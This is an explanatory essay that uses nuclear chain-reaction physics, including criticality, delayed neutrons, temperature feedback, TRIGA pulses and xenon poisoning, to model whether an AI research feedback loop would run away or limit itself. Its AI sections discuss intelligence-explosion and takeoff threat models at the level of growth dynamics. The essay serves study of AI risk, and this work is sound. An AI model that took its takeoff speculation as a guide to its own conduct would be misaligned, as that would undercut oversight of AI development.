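# Self-limiting chain reactions as a model of bounded AI takeoff

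## Chain reactions and the idea of a runaway in AI research

A self-limiting chain reaction weakens as it grows. The standard example is a suitably designed nuclear reactor, in which a rise in power heats the core and the heat leaves fewer neutrons to sustain the reaction. Since at least 2006, writers on artificial intelligence have used the nuclear chain reaction as a model for a runaway in AI research, in which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems. They mainly borrowed the idea of a threshold at which a reaction begins to run away. Whether an AI runaway would also slow itself down, as a reactor can, is a separate question that requires some reactor physics and economics to state properly.

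### Fission and the multiplication factor

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as that of uranium-235, after a neutron strikes it. Each split releases energy and, in uranium-235, an average of about 2.4 new neutrons. Some leak out of the reactor, other materials absorb some, and the rest cause further fissions. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of fissions that the neutrons from one fission cause. When k is 1, the reaction holds steady and physicists call the reactor critical, which is the normal condition of a working reactor. When k is below 1, the reactor is subcritical and the reaction dies away, and when k is above 1, it is supercritical and the reaction grows.

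Small differences in k compound because k multiplies the number of neutrons in every generation. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, a reaction with k = 0.99 has six or seven left after 500 generations (1,000 × 0.99^500), while one with k = 1.01 has about 145,000. A difference of 0.02 in k therefore changes the outcome by a factor of about 22,000, even though each individual fission is the same in both cases.

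Stray neutrons keep entering a subcritical pile of uranium, for instance from nuclei that split spontaneously, and each starts a short chain that dies out. If S neutrons enter per generation and each neutron leads to an average of k neutrons in the next, the population settles at S + Sk + Sk² + … = S/(1 − k). At k = 0.99, that is a hundred times S. The population settles at a higher level as k approaches 1, and grows without limit once k is 1 or more.

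Engineers usually work with reactivity, defined as (k − 1)/k, which measures how far a reactor is from exact balance. It is zero at criticality, about +0.0099 for k = 1.01 and about −0.0101 for k = 0.99. Engineers can describe the effect of a control rod or a temperature change by the reactivity it adds or removes.

The speed of the reaction also depends on the generation time, the time from one generation of neutrons to the next. For neutrons released at the instant of fission, this is around a millisecond in a typical core, so the 500 generations above would take about half a second.

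### Delayed neutrons and the dollar

Reactors are controllable because about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 fission arrive late. These delayed neutrons come from fission products that must first undergo a radioactive decay, which takes about 15 seconds on average. The other neutrons take about a millisecond. Although the delayed neutrons are few, they raise the overall average to roughly a tenth of a second (0.0065 × 15 seconds), about a hundred times as long. At k = 1.001, a reactor without delayed neutrons would multiply its power by 2.7 every second, too fast for an operator to manage. With them, power rises by about one per cent a second, which is slow enough for control rods to keep up.

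Delayed neutrons provide this protection only while the reaction needs them to sustain itself. Once k reaches about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons (those released at the instant of fission) can sustain the reaction alone. The reactor is then prompt critical, and above that point its power grows on the millisecond timescale. Physicists call the interval of reactivity between critical and prompt critical one dollar, and divide it into a hundred cents. A dollar equals a reactivity of 0.0065 in uranium-235 but only about 0.002 in plutonium-239, which releases fewer delayed neutrons. Operators of power reactors normally keep changes in reactivity within about 20 cents either way. The k of 1.01 in the earlier example corresponds to about a dollar and a half. At that level, a uranium reactor's power would increase 145-fold in roughly a second and a half, unless its reactivity fell first.

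### The feedback loop in AI research

The comparable loop in AI research runs through software. AI systems now write and debug code, propose experiments and analyse the results, and some of that work goes into building their successors. When this work succeeds, it raises algorithmic efficiency, so developers need less compute (computing capacity) to reach a given level of capability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, has fallen by a factor of 700 since 2019. Better algorithms let the same hardware train a more capable model, which then contributes more to the next round of research and improves the algorithms again.

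The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the runaway idea in a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better ones, and there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind.

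Good's "unquestionably" is doubtful because his premises imply a better machine but don't specify how much better it is or how much harder the next step has become. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, an explosion need not follow if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or if some other input, such as compute, holds the loop back. Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who did most to spread the nuclear comparison, also treated this as the question to work out. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) starts from Good's paragraph and examines the growth that comes from reinvesting intelligence in making more intelligence.

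A takeoff is a period in which AI capability rises much faster than before because AI does AI research. A very quick takeoff is informally called "foom". Self-sustaining acceleration is a stricter notion, in which AI progress speeds up even though human labour and compute stay fixed, so the speedup must come from the feedback loop of AI improving AI.

Cunningham and colleagues test for self-sustaining acceleration using elasticity, the percentage change in an output for a one per cent change in an input. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles. If the yearly addition to efficiency then more than doubles, the percentage growth rate rises, and it keeps rising for as long as that relationship holds. If the yearly addition exactly doubles, growth is exponential at a constant rate. If it less than doubles, efficiency still improves, but at a falling percentage rate. Which case applies depends on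 two effects, which must add up to more than 1 for self-sustaining acceleration. The first is the direct effect of past discoveries, which make new ones easier or harder to find. In the industries that economists have studied, from farming to semiconductors, this effect alone falls well short of the threshold. The second is the loop through AI, whose strength is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency multiplied by the elasticity of research output with respect to capability.

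This threshold is similar to k = 1 but not equivalent to it. A pile with k fixed at 1.01 grows by the same percentage in every generation, which the economists would call exponential growth. Self-sustaining acceleration requires that percentage to rise. Below the threshold, AI research still makes progress, whereas the reaction in a subcritical pile dies down.

The concept of generation time applies more easily to AI research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) borrows the term from population growth, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions to describe how long one cycle of an AI feedback loop takes. This time varies with the kind of improvement. An AI might redesign the software scaffolding around a model in seconds, while a better training method takes months and a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades.

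### Chicago Pile-1 as a model for AI

Talk of thresholds predates Good's paper. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote of a critical size for automata that build other automata, below which each generation degenerates and above which the process can become explosive. Yudkowsky tied the idea to a particular reactor in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter drafted in August 2006. The chapter describes how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from the atom as "moonshine" in 1933, nine years before the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Yudkowsky inferred that an AI might make a huge jump in intelligence on passing some threshold of criticality.

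The fuller version came in November 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were debating in blog posts, later published as a book, whether AI systems could improve themselves very quickly. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) retells the story of Chicago Pile-1, a stack of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team assembled in a squash court under the stands of a university stadium. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December 1942, with layer 57 in place, the team began to draw out the last control rod in steps. After the first step, Fermi correctly marked where the pen recording the radiation would level off. The pen levelled off again after each further step, as it should for a subcritical pile with a supply of stray neutrons. In mid-afternoon, Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this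 time the trace would keep climbing.

The pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for the 28 minutes that Fermi let it run. Those fourteen doublings multiplied the intensity roughly 16,000-fold, the figure given in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This rate fits the physics of delayed neutrons. At k = 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations, or just under two minutes if each lasts a tenth of a second. If all the neutrons had been prompt, with a generation time of a millisecond, the intensity would have doubled in little more than a second. Fermi knew about the delayed neutrons and stopped about nine cents above critical, far short of the dollar at which prompt neutrons alone would sustain the reaction.

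Yudkowsky used the story to show the contrast between a k of 0.9994 and a k of 1.0006. Someone who expected 57 layers to behave much like 56 would have been badly wrong, even though the 57th layer was the same kind of layer as the others. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the same book's website, uses this to argue against taking comfort in smooth progress curves, because the behaviour of the whole system changes when the factor gradually passes one. So Yudkowsky suggested looking at a self-improving AI from a distance and asking what its "average neutron multiplication factor" is.

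Yudkowsky also acknowledges limits to the comparison. Neutrons do the same thing in every generation, but nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same code again and again. Each improvement has to be a new discovery, and discoveries have no common unit, so an AI would not show the smooth, calculable growth of a uranium pile. Commenters raised a different objection: Fermi had a model that predicted the critical layer, and measurements confirmed it, while Yudkowsky had offered no quantitative model of AI. One commenter concluded that the story only made a takeoff plausible, which seems a fair verdict on the analogy as it stood in 2008.

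According to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace 2015), written for the research organisation AI Impacts, the chain-reaction analogy concerns a single pile, which stays nearly inert as people add material and then, past a critical mass, reacts much faster than its builders can act. The analogy has also been confused with a forecast that AI will leap forward as suddenly as explosives did. Grace reports that no explosive in 1940 was even twice as effective as TNT, and that by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent. Grace attributes that leap to the move from chemical to nuclear energy, with no energy source of intermediate strength between them, and sees no obvious counterpart in AI. Evidence about how abruptly the bomb arrived therefore has no bearing on whether an AI feedback loop has a threshold.

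*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, R = χa/σ, where a is the boost that a gain in AI research ability could give to later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that boost that survives testing, training and deployment into the next system, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small gain amplifies itself over successive development cycles if R is above 1, and its effects fade if R is below 1. Adding staff or compute speeds up progress but does not change R in the simplest form of the model, so fast progress is not by itself a sign of criticality.

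Burtsev had no direct measurements of a or σ and chose illustrative values. The nearest thing to a measurement is a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, who used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Since coding agents arrived, they put the gain per point at around 9 per cent, and rising. That would place AI research below the threshold in September 2026, though both numbers are very uncertain.

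Chicago Pile-1 is a poor guide to what happens beyond the threshold. Fermi ran it at too low an intensity for the complications of a power reactor to arise, and he ended the run himself. In a reactor at full power, heating changes reactivity, so the reaction alters its own multiplication factor, k. The AI debate of 2008 touched on this only in passing. Yudkowsky's *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) held that a process that can improve other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" when applied to itself, with almost no chance of anything in between. That is reasonable if k is fixed, since it is unlikely to be exactly 1. In the post that opens Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson had observed that when tools improve one another in a rapid burst, the burst usually runs out quickly. If growth in AI research likewise lowers its own k, passing the threshold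 starts a climb but does not determine how far it goes before the reaction weakens enough to stop it.

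## How heating slows a chain reaction

Heat lowers a reactor's k through several effects, some of which act much sooner than others. The quickest occurs inside the fuel and, in most power reactors, comes from uranium-238. This isotope makes up more than nine-tenths of the uranium in the fuel and usually captures a slow neutron without splitting.

### Doppler broadening

The neutrons from a fission start out fast. They lose energy by colliding with the nuclei of a moderator, a light material such as water or graphite, and once they are slow they are far more likely to split uranium-235. As they slow, they must pass through narrow bands of energy, called resonances, where uranium-238 captures neutrons very readily and so removes them from the chain reaction. The lowest of the strong resonances lies near 6.7 electronvolts.

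Capture depends on the neutron's energy relative to the nucleus, so the motion of the nucleus matters too. The US Department of Energy's training textbook *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* starts with a nucleus at rest, which captures only neutrons of one particular energy. If the nucleus is moving towards the neutron, it captures slightly slower neutrons, and if it is moving away, it captures slightly faster ones. The nuclei in solid fuel vibrate faster as the fuel heats up. Averaged over all of them, the resonance changes from a tall, narrow peak into a lower, wider one, an effect called Doppler broadening.

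A hot resonance captures more neutrons than a cold one in a fuel rod because of self-shielding. Heating lowers and widens the peak but hardly changes the area under it, so a very thin sheet of uranium would capture about the same number of neutrons hot or cold. In a rod, the outer layer captures nearly every neutron with an energy at the centre of the resonance, and almost none reach the uranium further in. Capture at that energy is already close to complete, so lowering the peak barely reduces it, while the wider edges capture neutrons that would otherwise have got through.

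In a crude example with two neighbouring energy bands, all the absorbing strength of cold fuel lies in the first band. About one neutron in 22,000 (e⁻¹⁰) crosses the rod in that band, and every neutron in the second band gets through. Heating spreads the same total strength equally over both bands. About one neutron in 150 (e⁻⁵) then gets through in each, so the rod captures more than 99 per cent of both groups, and total captures nearly double. Real broadening is much gentler, but it works in the same way.

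The fuel temperature coefficient is the change in reactivity for each degree the fuel warms. In water reactors that run on uranium-235, it usually lies between −1 × 10⁻⁵ and −5 × 10⁻⁵ per °C. At −3 × 10⁻⁵, a rise of 100 °C removes 0.003 of reactivity, or about 46 cents. The resonances widen roughly with the square root of the absolute temperature, so each further degree removes a little less reactivity than the one before.

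This feedback acts at once because fission deposits most of its heat in the fuel, where the uranium-238 also is. The water around the fuel warms seconds later, once the heat reaches it. For that reason the Department of Energy rates the fuel coefficient as more important than the water's in a sudden surge. Feedback that took several seconds to act would be of little use beyond prompt critical, the point at which prompt neutrons alone sustain the reaction.

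### Water, steam and the sign of the feedback

In most power reactors, the cooling water is also the moderator. When it warms, it expands and some of it leaves the core. The remaining water slows neutrons less efficiently, so more of them leak out or are captured at the resonances of uranium-238, which lowers reactivity. But the remaining water also absorbs fewer neutrons, so more of the slow ones reach the fuel, which raises reactivity. The moderator temperature coefficient is the net change in reactivity for each degree the water warms.

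Whether losing water raises or lowers k depends on how much water the core was designed to hold. One ratio of moderator to fuel gives the highest k. A core with less water than that is under-moderated, and warming slows its reaction because a further loss of water lowers k. A core with more water is over-moderated. Losing water brings it closer to the best ratio and raises k, so warming adds power, which warms the water further and adds more power still. Designers of water-moderated reactors choose under-moderation to avoid that cycle.

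The sign can also change with how operators run the plant. In pressurised-water reactors, they dissolve boric acid in the water because boron absorbs neutrons and offsets the surplus reactivity of fresh fuel. When this water expands, it carries some of the boron out of the core, which raises reactivity. Too much boron would make the moderator coefficient positive, so operators can use only a limited amount.

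Steam has a stronger effect than warm water because it displaces far more moderator. The void coefficient is the change in reactivity for each percentage point of the coolant's volume that turns to steam. In an under-moderated boiling-water reactor it is negative, so steam bubbles limit a rise in power. In the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, graphite was the moderator and the water mainly absorbed neutrons, so steam raised reactivity.

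A reactor with entirely negative coefficients can still surge in power when something cools it or compresses its steam, because negative coefficients resist change in both directions. With a moderator coefficient of −8.2 × 10⁻⁵ per °F, cooling the water by 5 °F adds 0.00041 of reactivity, about six cents. In a boiling-water reactor, a steam valve that closes suddenly raises the pressure and collapses some of the steam bubbles, and power can jump before more steam forms.

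### Warm hydrogen in TRIGA fuel

The clearest demonstrations of a self-limiting reaction come from the TRIGA, a small research reactor that the American company General Atomics developed in the 1950s. Its fuel is an alloy of uranium and zirconium hydride, so the fuel itself contains much of the moderator, hydrogen. Doppler broadening supplies only 15 to 20 per cent of the temperature feedback in standard TRIGA fuel, according to *TRIGA Reactor Characteristics*, a training manual from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

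The hydrogen accounts for most of the rest. Each hydrogen atom vibrates within a cage of zirconium atoms and can gain or lose energy only in steps of about 0.14 electronvolts. A slow neutron has about 0.025 electronvolts, so one that gains a full step from a vibrating hydrogen atom can leave with more than six times the energy it had. Hot fuel contains more vibrating atoms, so these collisions happen more often. A faster neutron travels further before a nucleus captures it. In standard fuel the average distance is about 3 centimetres, close to the thickness of a rod, so even a modest increase lets many more neutrons escape into the water between the rods. The water slows them down again, but the water and the metal cladding absorb some before they can return to the fuel. More neutrons also leak out of the core.

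The uranium and the hydrogen heat up together, so this feedback is as prompt as Doppler broadening, and it is stronger. The total feedback for a typical TRIGA is about −10 × 10⁻⁵ per °C, at least twice the usual figure for a power reactor.

The mechanism depends on the fuel. General Atomics also made a version with 70 per cent uranium-235 instead of 20 per cent, to make the core last longer. In that fuel a neutron travels only about 3 millimetres on average, and warming the hydrogen no longer drives many neutrons out of the rods. The designers added erbium, which strongly absorbs neutrons at about 0.5 electronvolts. As the fuel heats up, the hydrogen raises more neutrons to that energy and the erbium absorbs them. But the erbium gets used up. General Atomics calculated that after about 3,000 megawatt-days only a third of the important isotope, erbium-167, would be left, and that the feedback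 would then strengthen less with heat than in new fuel.

### The level at which power settles

When an operator adds reactivity slowly, power rises and the fuel warms until the warming has taken away as much reactivity as the operator put in. The reactor is then exactly critical again, at a higher power. Two conditions determine the new level. Let ρ be the inserted reactivity, α the size of the temperature coefficient and ΔT the rise in fuel temperature. The reaction is steady when

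αΔT = ρ.

The temperature is steady when the cooling removes heat as fast as fission produces it. If the cooling carries away h extra kilowatts for every degree of warming, the extra power at the plateau is

ΔP = hΔT = hρ/α.

The feedback therefore determines how much hotter the fuel gets, and the cooling determines how much power corresponds to that temperature. Doubling h doubles the extra power without changing the strength of the feedback.

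Riede and Boeck (2013) followed this process in a Vienna reactor by raising a control rod in steps and recording each new power level, as described in *Numerical simulation of non-steady state neutron kinetics of the TRIGA Mark II*. The first step raised the power 270-fold, from 35 watts to 9.5 kilowatts, with no measurable change in fuel temperature. At such low power there is very little heat to slow the reaction. At the last recorded level, the reactor produced 189 kilowatts and the fuel was at 130 °C. Between 9.5 and 189 kilowatts, the power rose by about 1.9 kilowatts for every degree the fuel warmed. With a coefficient of 10 × 10⁻⁵ per °C, a reactivity insertion of 0.001 (about 14 cents) would warm the fuel by 10 °C and raise the power by 19 kilowatts.

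While the fuel was below about 55 °C, a simple model matched the reactor's measured power to within 4 per cent. In hotter fuel, where the feedback was strong, power rose well past its new level and then fell back to it. In the model, the fuel takes about 0.3 seconds to shed heat and the coolant about 3 seconds. Temperature lags behind power, so power can pass its eventual level before the fuel is hot enough to hold it there.

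An operator can also change the power at which the reactor levels off. As a rule of thumb, each extra kilowatt in a TRIGA reduces reactivity by a quarter of a cent, so reaching 1,000 kilowatts uses up about $2.50 of reactivity. The loss varies between reactors. *A new model with Serpent for the first criticality benchmarks* (2017) gives a measured loss of $1.36 for one TRIGA at full power, which the reactor's operators made up by raising the control rods. Negative feedback keeps the power stable at whatever level the rods and cooling allow, which can be high.

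### A pulse that ends itself

Adding $2.50 of reactivity over several minutes brings the reactor to ordinary operation at full power, but adding the same amount in a tenth of a second takes it far beyond prompt critical. TRIGA operators make the rapid addition deliberately, to produce short, intense bursts of neutrons.

Ravnik's *Reactor Physics of Pulsing* describes a procedure that starts with the reactor idling at about 100 watts and one special control rod fully inserted. Compressed air shoots that rod out of the core in about a tenth of a second. Power then grows by a factor of 2.7 every few milliseconds. The fuel heats up much faster than it can pass heat to the water, and the rising temperature lowers the fuel's reactivity until the power collapses.

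The standard model of this process carries the names of the physicists Klaus Fuchs, who wrote a Los Alamos report on the subject in 1946, and Lothar Nordheim. A closely related version goes by the name Fuchs–Hansen. Let P be the power, E the energy released so far, ρ′ the reactivity inserted beyond prompt critical and Λ the generation time of the prompt neutrons. Every unit of energy warms the fuel and removes an amount of reactivity γ. The power then obeys

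dP/dt = (ρ′ − γE)P/Λ.

The model treats the whole core as a single point and leaves out delayed neutrons. It assumes that the rod is out before heating matters, that no heat leaves the fuel during the pulse, and that γ stays constant. These assumptions are reasonable for a pulse that lasts a few hundredths of a second.

Power is the rate at which energy accumulates, so P = dE/dt. Dividing the first equation by this gives

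dP/dE = (ρ′ − γE)/Λ,

and, if the starting power is negligible, integrating gives

P = (ρ′E − ½γE²)/Λ.

Power peaks at ρ′²/(2γΛ), where dP/dE is zero and E = ρ′/γ. It returns to zero at E = 2ρ′/γ, the total energy of the pulse, so the pulse releases half its energy after the peak. At the peak, the heat has cancelled all of ρ′, but the core is still full of neutrons. Each later prompt generation is slightly smaller than the last, so the reaction continues to release energy as it dies down.

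Writing E_max for the total, 2ρ′/γ, turns the same result into

dE/dt = (ρ′/Λ) E (1 − E/E_max).

This is the logistic equation, best known from models of a population that grows towards the most its surroundings can support. Its solution, with time t measured from the moment of peak power, is an S-shaped curve:

E = E_max / (1 + e^(−ρ′t/Λ)).

At first the energy grows almost exponentially. Its percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, so when the energy is at 1 per cent of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only 1 per cent. Estimating the ceiling from this early stretch would therefore require very precise measurements. If cumulative progress in AI followed the same curve, it would be fastest halfway to its ceiling, so half of the total progress would still remain when the pace began to drop.

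Doubling ρ′ doubles a pulse's total energy and quadruples its peak power. A shorter generation time Λ makes the pulse faster and raises its peak but leaves the total energy unchanged, because Λ does not appear in 2ρ′/γ. Prompt neutrons in the 70 per cent fuel live for about 19 millionths of a second, against 39 in standard fuel, so the same insertion gives a narrower and higher pulse. If the temperature coefficients are equal, both fuels release the same energy and reach the same final temperature.

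In a TRIGA pulse recorded on 9 January 2003, a reactivity insertion of $1.994 raised power to a peak of 523 megawatts, about two thousand times the 250 kilowatts at which a typical small TRIGA runs steadily. Power stayed above half that peak for 21.7 milliseconds. The pulse released 12.55 megawatt-seconds, or about 3.5 kilowatt-hours, and the highest measured fuel temperature was 259 °C.

The simple model fits this pulse well. It predicts a width at half the peak of about 3.5Λ/ρ′, or just under 22 milliseconds with typical TRIGA values (a generation time of 43 millionths of a second and a delayed fraction of 0.007). The total energy should be four times the peak power multiplied by Λ/ρ′, which gives 12.9 megawatt-seconds, about 3 per cent above the measured value. The starting power mostly affects the timing. If the reactor had started at 1,000 watts instead of 100, the peak would have come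 about 15 milliseconds sooner, at almost the same height.

The model's details are less reliable. *Evaluation of Approximations in Reactor Pulse* (Vavtar and Snoj, 2021) compared it with a fuller model that includes delayed neutrons, heat loss and fuel properties that change with temperature. The simple model overestimated peak power and underestimated total energy. The error in energy matters more for safety because the energy heats the fuel.

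Predictions of peak power are also very sensitive to the inputs. In *Evaluation of the Fuchs-Nordheim model including heat capacity variation*, Barros, Cabral and colleagues (2026) calculated a peak of 297 megawatts for a $3 insertion, or 327 megawatts when they let the fuel's heat capacity rise with temperature. For the same insertion, they cite a peak of about 1,200 megawatts from Svajger, Calic and colleagues (2024), who collected the data from every pulse since 1991 at the Jožef Stefan Institute's TRIGA in Slovenia. Barros and colleagues attribute the gap to inputs such as the generation time. They used 100 millionths of a second, more than twice the typical value, which would explain much of the gap. A wrong generation time does not affect the predicted rise in temperature, so a model can predict the heating well even when its peak power is far off.

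The reaction can continue after a pulse ends. The total energy released in the pulse removes 2ρ′ of reactivity, so the reactor finishes as far below prompt critical as it started above it. Prompt critical is one dollar above critical, so in the simple model a $3 insertion leaves the reactor a dollar below critical, a $2 insertion leaves it exactly critical and a $1.50 insertion leaves it 50 cents above critical.

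After a small pulse, delayed neutrons keep the reaction going and the power settles at a plateau like the one the Vienna reactor reached. After a large pulse, the heat ends the burst and leaves the reactor subcritical, but Ravnik points out that it would soon return to power as the fuel cooled, because the special rod would still be out of the core. An automatic system therefore drops the control rods about five seconds after the pulse to keep the reactor shut down.

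### The hottest point in the fuel

A pulse can end itself and still destroy the fuel. The average rise in fuel temperature follows from the same model. If the pulse removes 2ρ′ of reactivity and each degree removes α, then

ΔT = 2ρ′/α.

This formula does not include the fuel's heat capacity. Fuel that absorbs more heat per degree lets the pulse release more energy before the feedback stops it, so the temperature ends up the same. A designer can lower the final temperature only with a smaller insertion or a stronger coefficient.

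The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, considered this kind of accident when it reviewed the safety of a TRIGA at the University of California, Davis. In its analysis, the operator named the accidental rapid insertion of reactivity as the most credible event of its type. The margin can be narrow. Safety analysts have put the largest tolerable sudden insertion at $1.90 of reactivity for a TRIGA already running at about one megawatt with heavily used fuel.

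In that reactor the delayed fraction is 0.0075, so the excess above prompt critical is 0.90 × 0.0075 = 0.00675. The temperature coefficient is 5.55 × 10⁻⁵ per °C, which gives an average rise of 2 × 0.00675 / (5.55 × 10⁻⁵), or about 243 °C. The hottest point warms 3.69 times as much as the average (the peaking factor), so it heats up by about 898 °C, from 200 °C to 1,098 °C. The safety limit is 1,100 °C, because gas pressure inside hotter fuel could burst the cladding.

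Repeating the calculation for $2.80 doubles the excess above prompt critical:

| | $1.90 inserted | $2.80 inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Excess above prompt critical | 0.00675 | 0.0135 |
| Average temperature rise | 243 °C | 486 °C |
| Hottest point, starting from 200 °C | 1,098 °C | 1,995 °C |
| Reactivity when the pulse ends | 10 cents above critical | 80 cents below critical |

The feedback still ends the larger pulse, and it leaves the reactor further below prompt critical than the smaller pulse does. But the hottest fuel would be almost 900 °C over its limit. In a real core, that fuel would fail before it got that hot, and the model's assumptions would no longer hold. The average fuel temperature would not reveal the damage because, at about 686 °C, it is well within the limit.

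Some cores tolerate much larger insertions than others. According to the IAEA, standard TRIGA fuel has safely withstood many $4 pulses, and the IAEA's coefficient for a typical TRIGA is nearly twice as large as the one in this calculation. The manual also argues that a pulse starting from high power produces a lower peak temperature than the same pulse starting from low power, because the feedback is stronger in hot fuel.

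That argument holds for the type of fuel in the $1.90 case when it is fresh. Its coefficient grows by half between 20 °C and 200 °C, from 5.16 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.73 × 10⁻⁵ per °C, and the tolerable insertion rises from $2.01 to $2.25. At 39 per cent burnup, the coefficient grows only from 5.08 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.55 × 10⁻⁵ per °C over the same range. That is too little to make up for starting 180 °C hotter, so the tolerable insertion falls from $1.99 to $1.90.

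## Fission-product poisoning and the failures of self-limitation

Heat slows a chain reaction within seconds or less. Some fission products also slow it by capturing neutrons, but they act over hours or weeks. Physicists call the resulting loss of reactivity fission-product poisoning, and the strongest poison is xenon-135. It once shut down a new reactor, and it later helped create the conditions for the explosion at Chernobyl.

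### Iodine-135 and xenon-135

A nucleus's capture cross-section measures how readily it captures neutrons, in barns (1 barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Xenon-135 has a cross-section of 2.6 million barns for slow neutrons, roughly 4,000 times that of uranium-235, so even a trace of it absorbs a noticeable share of the neutrons in a core.

According to the Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)*, 95 per cent of the xenon-135 in a reactor comes from the decay of iodine-135, and the rest comes directly from fission. About six fissions in a hundred produce tellurium-135, which decays to iodine-135 with a half-life of 19 seconds. Iodine-135 captures few neutrons, but it decays to xenon-135 with a half-life of 6.57 hours, and the xenon decays with a half-life of 9.10 hours. A running reactor therefore holds a stock of iodine that will turn into poison over the following hours,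 even if the operators shut the reactor down.

Xenon-135 disappears either by decaying or by capturing a neutron, which turns it into xenon-136, a very weak absorber. At steady power, production and removal balance. Let F be the number of fissions per second in a cubic centimetre, φ the neutron flux (the number of neutrons crossing a square centimetre each second), σ the cross-section and λ the fraction of the xenon that decays each second. A hundred fissions yield about 6.3 atoms of xenon-135 in all, so the amount X settles where

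0.063F = (λ + σφ)X.

The fission rate F rises in proportion to the neutron flux φ. At low flux, decay removes most of the xenon, so doubling the power doubles the xenon concentration X. At high flux, neutron capture removes most of it, so doubling the power doubles both production and removal, and X hardly changes. Decay and capture remove xenon at equal rates when the flux is about 8 × 10¹² neutrons per cm² per second. In a reactor that starts without xenon, the concentration takes 40 to 50 hours to reach equilibrium.

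Xenon can therefore lower a running reactor's reactivity by at most about 0.026, or four dollars. If every xenon atom captured a neutron, xenon would absorb 6.3 of the roughly 240 neutrons that a hundred fissions release.

After a shutdown the loss can be much larger, because the iodine keeps producing xenon and there are no neutrons left to burn it away. A power reactor with a flux of 5 × 10¹³ holds about five atoms of iodine-135 for each atom of xenon-135. By the half-lives above, its xenon peaks at 2.6 times the running level about nine hours after shutdown and returns to the running level about 32 hours after shutdown. At the peak, the xenon absorbs nearly nine dollars of reactivity. The peak comes later in reactors with a higher flux, and the Department of Energy's *Xenon-135 Response to Reactor Shutdown* puts it at 10 to 11 hours. A reactor without enough reactivity in reserve can't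 restart until the xenon has decayed.

### What xenon does when power rises

When a reactor's power rises, heat steadies it, but xenon amplifies the rise in the first hours. The extra neutrons burn xenon away at once, while the extra iodine produced by fission takes hours to decay into more. With less xenon to absorb neutrons, reactivity goes up, which pushes power up further.

If the same reactor doubles its flux from 2.5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹³, the calculated xenon level falls by a quarter over about three hours, which adds roughly 75 cents of reactivity. The xenon then takes about 15 hours to return to its old level. It finally settles 14 per cent above that level, which removes about 43 cents of reactivity relative to the start. Xenon therefore reinforces the rise in power for most of the first day before it begins to oppose it.

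After a cut in power, xenon burns away more slowly while iodine from the earlier, higher power keeps decaying into xenon, so the poison builds up and pushes power down further. According to *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)*, xenon peaks 7 to 8 hours after a cut from full to half power and levels off after 50 to 60 hours.

In a large core, these delays can make power swing from one side to the other. If power rises slightly on the left, the xenon there burns away and power rises more. When operators hold total power constant, power on the right must fall, and xenon builds up there. Hours later, the extra iodine on the left has become xenon, the xenon on the right has decayed, and the swing reverses. A full cycle takes about 15 hours. Local power can change by a factor of three or more while the total barely moves, so an operator who watches only the total could miss the swing. Strong negative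 temperature feedback damps the swings.

### Samarium and the loss of fuel

The other important poison, samarium-149, is stable, so only neutron capture removes it. Its production and removal both rise in proportion to flux, so its equilibrium level is the same at any power. The IAEA puts the greatest loss of reactivity from samarium in a running reactor at 0.01. The build-up takes about 20 days, according to *Samarium 149 Response To Reactor Shutdown*. After a shutdown, more samarium forms from the decay of promethium-149, and the excess stays in the core until the reactor runs again and burns it off.

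Fuel depletion is even slower. A reactor uses slightly more than a gram of uranium-235 per megawatt-day of heat, so one that produces 3,000 megawatts consumes three or four kilograms a day out of a few tonnes. Some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium, which replaces part of the loss. Depletion depends on the total energy released, not on how fast the reactor releases it, so it does nothing to restrain a surge.

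Reactor builders postpone this limit. The Department of Energy explains that they load more fuel than a critical core needs and offset the surplus with control rods and burnable poisons, which are neutron absorbers such as boron and gadolinium that lose their effect as they capture neutrons. Ideally, the absorbers weaken as fast as the fuel runs down. When the surplus is gone, the operators refuel.

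### Hanford's B Reactor

Xenon poisoning first appeared at Hanford, in Washington state, where the chemical company DuPont had built the B Reactor to make plutonium for the Manhattan Project. According to *Seven Decades Past, A New Dawn* (Davis, 2014), the chain reaction began shortly before midnight on 26 September 1944. Within a few hours of reaching power, the reaction began to fade, and it eventually died out. Later it restarted on its own.

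Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont plotted the decline overnight and recognised the pattern of radioactive decay. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room*, the physicist John Wheeler then proposed that iodine was decaying into a xenon isotope that absorbed neutrons, and Fermi's calculations confirmed it. The xenon had stopped the reaction, which resumed as the xenon decayed.

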